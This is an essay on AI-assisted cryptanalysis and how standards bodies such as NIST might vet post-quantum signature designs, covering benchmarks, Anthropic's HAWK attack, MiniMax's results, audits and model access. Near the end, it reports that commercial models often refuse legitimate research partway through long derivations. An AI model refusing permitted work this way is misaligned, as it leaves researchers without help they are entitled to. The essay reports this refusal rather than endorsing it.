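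### What the release shows about Chinese laboratories

The mathematical results in the table came from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the RSA records came from Anthropic and Cognition. MiniMax's earlier contribution to AI mathematics was more modest. On 9 June it published an article about MaxProof, a method for getting its M3 model to write better proofs. With MaxProof, M3 scored above the human gold-medal threshold on problems from both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 US olympiad.

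MaxProof uses a model that writes proofs and is also trained to judge and repair them. For each problem, it runs an evolutionary search with extra computing, producing many attempts and developing the more promising ones. Judging is the hard part because a proof can look convincing and still contain a mistake, and if the judging is too lenient, the search will favour such proofs.

Olympiad problems are difficult, but their setters already know the answers, and the best school students solve them in a few hours. In July 2025, the American companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's olympiad. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in November with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights anyone could download. MaxProof therefore showed that MiniMax was catching up with these companies.

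The July results in cryptanalysis also suggested that Chinese models were behind others. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only Chinese model that Fluri and colleagues tested, and it scored lowest. However, it is an open-weight model, and Chinese companies may already have had stronger unreleased models.

MIM's attacks, published less than four months later, are a clear advance on MaxProof and on GLM-5.2's results. Nobody had published a collision in Waterfall or a working key-recovery program for ROLLO-I, so MIM could not have found either in its training data.

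The release is good evidence that at least one Chinese company can use its own model to produce original research that outsiders can test, but weak evidence that Chinese laboratories have caught up with the leading American ones. Anthropic's model attacked HAWK while NIST was still considering it, and the theorems from the autumn were harder still. It is also hard to judge from one company's results what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai could do with their best internal models.

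Cryptanalysis may suit a company in MiniMax's position. There are many old designs to attack, and a model can test most of its ideas on an ordinary computer, without the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. Running an attack also replaces the hardest part of MaxProof, since a working key shows that the idea was right. A Chinese laboratory could therefore do well at breaking ciphers while still trailing on long proofs, where each attempt takes more computation and mistakes are harder to detect.

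## What AI-assisted cryptanalysis implies for vetting new designs

In February 2023, members of NIST's post-quantum mailing list discussed AI codebreaking under the heading *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* One suggested asking a future ChatGPT for ciphers that only brute force could break. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that cryptographers still did not consider AI a viable way to attack algorithms. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, the cryptographer Cong Ling told the same mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Saarinen reproduced the message in a talk in August.

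The rules for vetting designs predate AI-assisted cryptanalysis. They are based on the assumptions that skilled attackers are scarce and that a design earns some trust by withstanding their attacks for years.

### How much survival is worth

If 300 of 1,000 new schemes contain a serious flaw and expert review catches 60% of those, 820 schemes pass review, of which 120, or about 15%, are flawed. If an independent AI search then catches half of the remaining flawed schemes, 760 schemes are left, of which 60, or about 8%, are flawed. These rates are only illustrative.

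"Independent" here means that the AI search is as likely to find a flaw the reviewers missed as one they caught. Independence is unlikely if the reviewers had already used the same models.

| Further search | Flawed schemes it catches, of the 120 left | Chance that a surviving scheme is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% |
| Independent of the first review | 60 | 8% |
| Shares most of the reviewers' blind spots | 12 | 13% |
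| Shares all of the reviewers' blind spots | 0 | 15% |

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these cases applies. A design team could truthfully report that its scheme had passed two searches, and readers would assume a risk of 8% when the risk was still 15%.

The July benchmark gives some idea of how much AI models overlap in the weaknesses they find. The five models Fluri and colleagues tested identified largely the same ones and differed mainly in whether they could turn them into working attacks. Claude Mythos 5 alone broke 12 of the 14 schemes that fell at full strength, so the other four models together added only two. Giving Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two added nine. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because any of the models can find an obvious coding error.

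The tests on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, are harder to dismiss. They cover a misuse in which the owner keeps one secret but changes a public setting. The attack gets harder as the attacker sees fewer settings. The best published attack takes about an hour with 15 settings and about 33 hours with 11. All six models tested failed in both cases. If six reviewers had each run one of these models on those cases, all six would have passed a scheme that people already knew how to attack.

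*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a risk in software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three models come from similar training, the first introduces flaws that the other two are poorly equipped to find. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A designer takes the same risk by drafting a cryptographic scheme with a model's help and then asking a closely related model to attack it.

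A flaw that every current model misses is still a risk, even if attackers use the same models. A signature standard has to last for decades, and in that time someone could train a better model or a human could find the flaw.

Mixing models helps to some extent. Saarinen has models from different vendors check each other's work because their training differs. With 25 settings on AIMer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded where four other models failed, but two of those four were also Anthropic's, so a model's vendor is a poor guide to what it will miss. Human reviewers are still the most obvious choice for catching what models miss, which is a good reason not to let AI tests replace them.

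The benchmark also suggests a real catch rate, since Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, or 86%. If a scheme had a 30% chance of a flaw before a search with that catch rate, surviving the search would lower the chance to about 6%. That figure is too low for a new design, because the 49 schemes contain flaws that people had already found, the model may have remembered some of the published attacks, and the benchmark excludes any flaw that only reduces the theoretical work an attack requires.

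### What a designer could run and report

Fluri and colleagues offer the benchmark partly as a way to stress-test candidates before anyone deploys them. There is a good case for using it even earlier, before designers submit their schemes. All five models broke 24 of the 49 schemes in the first tier, and in each case the weakness was visible from the source code alone. A common weakness was an authentication tag that did not cover the message's length, so two different inputs could get the same tag. Memorized attacks may have helped the models with those schemes, but all five also broke LIMA, a post-quantum scheme with no published practical attack. LIMA's specification does not require the recipient to reject oddly encoded messages, an omission its designers could have fixed by adding a sentence.

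If a model breaks a new scheme, the designer repairs or abandons it. A failure to break the scheme is much harder to interpret, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence of security. Mythos 5 failed 386 tasks both when given two hours and when given sixteen. In a meaningful fraction of these, it had found a genuine break but never delivered a working attack. A team that recorded only wins and losses would count these failures as evidence that its scheme was secure. The sixteen-hour run also failed 12 tasks that the two-hour run had solved, which the researchers attributed to chance.

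Models also give up too early. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Tsinghua University, describes one form of this as "authority hallucination", in which a model reads that one approach has stalled and concludes that no approach can work. Anthropic's researcher had seen something similar with AES. More reading doesn't always help, either. When Fluri and colleagues gave a model the published attack on a scheme called pqsigrm, it pursued that attack and missed a forgery requiring far less work, which it had found without the paper.

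A useful test report would therefore include:

- the models and versions, the number of attempts, and the hours and money spent on each
- what the models could read, with at least some runs in which they saw only the specification and code
- the results on a series of weakened versions, up to full strength
- partial attacks, and any attack that made the designers change the scheme
- the full logs, so that reviewers can look for breaks that a model found but did not finish

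The weakened versions matter most because they show whether the model's attempt was a serious test of the scheme. If the model cannot break a version that should fall to 2^30 or 2^40 operations, its failure against the full scheme is very weak evidence of security. If it breaks the first three versions but not the fourth, the result shows roughly how much security margin is left. The designers should build these versions themselves. Fluri and colleagues had an AI model help build many of theirs, and each of the five tested models scored eight or nine wins from flaws that the weakening had accidentally introduced.

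Designers would be testing their own schemes, and might run a cheap model twice and report that it found no attack. But they already write their own security analysis, and reviewers know to distrust it. Anyone can also expose a lazy test by rerunning it with a better model, and a team that reported no attacks will look foolish if someone then breaks its scheme in two hours.

I worry more about selection bias. If a team tries 20 variants and submits the only one its models couldn't break, it has partly selected for weaknesses that those models miss.

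 The report should list the discarded variants too, so that readers can allow for this.

Whether a design team could meet such a requirement depends on the cost. Each of Anthropic's July attacks used about $100,000 of model time, which few university teams could spend on a submission. Liu and colleagues report that model use for 13 practical attacks on reduced versions of Keccak and on hash functions built from AES cost under $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. A standards body could reasonably ask for the cheaper tests and leave the expensive searches to later rounds.

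### Auditing code and proofs

Most of the July models' full-strength breaks, and more than a dozen of MIM's findings, came from bugs in reference code. AI is already good at finding such bugs in far more important code. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares how different cryptographic libraries handle the same input and uses AI to judge which differences are dangerous. It found a critical flaw in a library that runs on billions of devices, and bugs in a library used by a major web browser and in another included in major Linux distributions. If widely used libraries contain such flaws, reference code that a few academics wrote for a competition probably does too.

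AI has made it easier to write a second implementation of a scheme to compare with the first. Saarinen and several doctoral students implemented three new schemes twice each, once in readable Python that follows the paper and once in fast Rust, and checked that both gave the same results. Each scheme took a week or two, and Saarinen estimates that it would have taken five times as long without AI.

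The best time for an audit is before submission, when there is no reviewed version of the code to preserve. NIST could require an audit for entry.

A clean audit shouldn't count for much as evidence of security, though, because code can match a faulty specification. HAWK's specification claimed several guarantees beyond resistance to forgery. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that this claim fails for HAWK as specified, because the official program hardly checks whether a public key is valid. An audit also has to test the designers' security claims, since only comparing the program with the specification would have missed this flaw.

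Security proofs need the same scrutiny. In a December 2025 message from NIST to its mailing list, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Yi-Kai Liu (2025) encouraged people to attack the candidates and to look for errors in their specifications and proofs. Few people have time to look for such errors. Saarinen notes that the full versions of some 2026 conference papers run to 80 pages, 50 of them proofs in appendices that reviewers did not have to read. He predicts that conferences that already ask for code will start asking for machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution.

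A sound proof checker would have stopped KINDI by rejecting its designers' faulty proof, but it would not have saved HAWK, whose underlying problem turned out to be easier than its designers had assumed. The tools for checking the kind of proof cryptographers mostly write are still developing, and an expert has to confirm that the theorem is the right one, as Matthew Green pointed out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*.

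### The cost of checking

The August paper by Lukasz Olejnik and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki on eight failed constructions shows that once ideas for attacks are easy to generate, the work shifts to checking them. Exact tests eliminate most of their agents' proposals. These tests include calculations that must produce a particular value and counterexamples that anyone can verify. A researcher then decides whether a surviving result really contradicts what the designers promised. Olejnik writes in *AI grinding* that the hard part is "[g]etting rid of bad ideas" rather than getting ideas.

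Olejnik's doctorate is in computer science, not cryptography or mathematics. His examples include:

- **An encryption scheme for computing on encrypted data.** Random noise should hide the secret, but under conditions that the paper allows the noise disappears, and in the usual case anyone can then compute the secret key from the public one.
- **The electronic voting protocol.** The fake receipts that should protect voters under pressure differ statistically from genuine ones.
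- **A commitment scheme**, which lets someone seal a value and reveal it later. The check accepts a value of zero that it should reject, so the same sealed commitment can open to any message.

The encryption paper is the most worrying for journals. A journal of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) received it in May and published it in August. Olejnik found the failure on the first day of searching. Reviewers had about three months and could have run the same kind of search.

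But a short calculation can confirm each of these failures, and a workflow that relies on exact tests will naturally find failures of that kind. A practical attack can be checked in much the same way, by running it.

A reviewer checking a theoretical attack has to follow the whole argument. One step may succeed less often than the author assumes, or the estimate may leave out the work of searching a huge table, and either mistake can eliminate the attack's advantage over brute force. Experiments on small versions help, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the results hold at full size.

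AI can reduce this work too. On 25 June, Ling and three colleagues published the rival attack on HAWK, which depended on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to build a version of the attack in 48 hours, with perhaps a few hundred prompts. When he doubled the size of a toy version from 8 to 16, a number that determines how many attempts the attack needs rose from about 242 to 87,330. That is a factor of roughly 360, while the paper's estimate allowed for about eight. Saarinen published his objection on 5 July, and Ling later accepted that one of the assumptions was invalid.

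Tests at two toy sizes do not prove how the attack behaves in general, but they were enough to show everyone which step was faulty. AI made Saarinen much faster, but the work still needed an expert. He is an experienced cryptographer who planned the work in small pieces and tested each one, and he says that models can't reliably do anything very advanced from a single request.

Reviewers will need to check attacks quickly, because people can now generate plausible ones faster than anyone can read them. A mailing list or conference could ask anyone claiming a practical attack to submit a program that carries it out, and anyone claiming a theoretical attack to submit a version that runs against a reduced target. Liu and colleagues extrapolate in their own research only after a small attack has succeeded, which they treat as the check on a model's mathematics.

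Such a rule would be harmful if organizers used it to reject everything else. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 was correct, even though it remained theoretical for 12 years. It would be better to use the rule to decide what reviewers read first. As a longer-term solution, Fluri and colleagues suggest writing the rules of each security game in a proof system so that a computer can check theoretical attacks as well. That would also require a precise way to count an attack's operations, and cryptographers often disagree on how to count them.

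### Who can run the strongest models

A designer can run these tests only with a model that they can access and that does not refuse the task. On the hardest weakened versions in the July benchmark, Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes by genuine cryptanalysis, while the other four models broke about one each. Fluri and colleagues could use Mythos 5 only because they were working with Anthropic. A designer without that connection might have run the best commercially available model, found nothing, and submitted a scheme that Anthropic's staff could break quickly.

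The companies' safeguards, which kept two newer models out of the July tests, add to the problem and will probably become stricter. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the methods they used to find weaknesses in existing systems and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to build new attacks. A filter has trouble distinguishing a designer testing a new signature scheme from an attacker targeting someone else's, because both make the same requests.

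Vetted access is the usual answer. Green had to give OpenAI pictures of a driver's licence to continue a hobby project with its coding tool, and MiniMax takes requests for MIM by email. Such checks are a nuisance for an established professor but a bigger obstacle for a student, someone at an unknown institution or a researcher in a country that the company's government distrusts. Saarinen compares the restrictions on American models with US government attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s.

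Even a designer who gets access to the model has to show an unpublished scheme to a company whose researchers publish attacks. The company can also change or retire the model, and then nobody can repeat the test. This is especially a problem when the model fails to find an attack, because the logs are then the only evidence left. A program that recovers a key can still be run without the model.

Liu and colleagues propose an "Open Oracle", a public cryptanalysis system built on open-weight models that anyone can inspect. They argue that designing and standardizing a cipher takes five to ten years, while people can copy an automated attack immediately, so designers and evaluators need the same analytical power as attackers before a scheme goes into use. They also complain that commercial models often refuse legitimate research partway through a long derivation. They used both open-weight and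 commercial models to get their own results, which include a collision in a six-round version of Keccak that had been a public challenge for 15 years. Open models may therefore be good enough for much of this work if researchers set them up well.

However, a public system that finds flaws in next year's candidate designs would also find flaws in last decade's products, which people can't replace quickly. Giving attackers and defenders the same system protects a designer who can still change the scheme much more than a hospital with equipment that nobody can update.

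A standards body could avoid most of this difficulty by having the companies run the tests. Each company would attack every candidate with the same budget, give the results to the designers first, and publish them with the logs after a fixed delay. Small and large teams would be treated alike, and no company would have to give others access to its model. The main weakness is that companies might not report failed attacks honestly, though CIRG has already asked AI companies to report them. A company gains publicity from a break and almost nothing from announcing that it spent $100,000 without finding one, so the standards body would have to agree on the list of targets in advance.

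### What standards bodies have changed

So far, AI-assisted cryptanalysis implies very little for vetting new designs. On 14 May, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) invited the designers of the nine third-round signature schemes to submit updated specifications. Quantum Computing Report gives 14 August as the deadline for changes and 2027 as the date of the next conference. After Anthropic's attack on HAWK appeared, the other teams had 17 days before that deadline to look for a similar weakness in their own designs.

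HAWK's withdrawal left eight candidates, none based on lattices. NIST had started the contest in 2022 to reduce its reliance on structured lattices, which now looks like good judgement given Anthropic's quantum attack. In *Q&A*, Sandle (2026) counts four papers presenting that attack.

NIST (2026) issued a *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* on 3 December, the day after the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption. But neither NIST nor the IACR appears to have required AI testing, or changed a timetable because of AI, by early December. NIST could hardly have included such a requirement in its 2022 call, but it could still ask the eight remaining teams for test reports during the third round.

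NIST could also take more account of revisions. Yi-Kai Liu wrote in December 2025 that some schemes had changed significantly during the second round. Failed attacks on an earlier version may be only weak evidence that the current one is secure, and human reviewers rarely have the energy to start again. AI models can repeat every earlier test within days. NIST might reasonably refuse to choose a scheme until its final version has been public for, say, a year and has been retested in this way.

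It is hard to say whether AI should make competitions shorter or longer. Models can search a design in days, which seems to allow shorter rounds, but people still took nearly a month to check Anthropic's AES attack. No closing date can rule out a stronger model appearing a week after the winner is announced, so the practical response is to keep testing after standardization and to build systems that can switch schemes, as CIRG also recommends.

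### Old designs and new ones

The attacks offer some support for sticking with old designs. HAWK dates from 2022, and the problem behind SBC-VOLE from 2024. AES is about 25 years old, and AI has only improved an attack on seven of its rounds that is still infeasible. Each failed search for a flaw lowers the chance that one remains, and old designs have been through more of these searches.

For ciphers and hash functions, age is mostly a good sign of security, provided that people have studied the design. Age is only a rough measure of how much effort they put into it. Waterfall was 18 years old when MIM broke it, but almost nobody had looked at it since 2009.

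The argument is much weaker for public-key schemes. The undisclosed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found seem to be in the older systems. Green had suggested in July that this might happen because too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including the one behind RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. A long literature can also help an attacker. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found the HAWK attack after an extensive review of published research, and far more has been published on a 40-year-old scheme than on HAWK.

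Any flaw that remains in RSA is one that human experts have missed for decades. If AI models have different blind spots from people, they should find a larger share of those flaws than another group of human experts would.

Breaking a new design early also causes far less disruption. HAWK's designers withdrew it in a day, and no user had to do anything. By contrast, BagheeraAltered reports that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key in website certificates on 15 March 2027, and that Cloudflare has moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. Green thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing its public-key cryptography when AI became good at attacking it.

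The remaining signature candidates show how easily people can misjudge a design's age. *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), a set of conference slides, lists "20+ years of cryptanalysis" as an advantage of schemes based on UOV, an old signature design. Four of NIST's eight remaining candidates belong to this family. One is plain UOV, which has public keys of around 200 kilobytes. The other three, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, add mathematical structure to shrink the keys. Most of those 20 years of analysis did not cover the added structure, and Mythos Preview exploited extra structure in HAWK.
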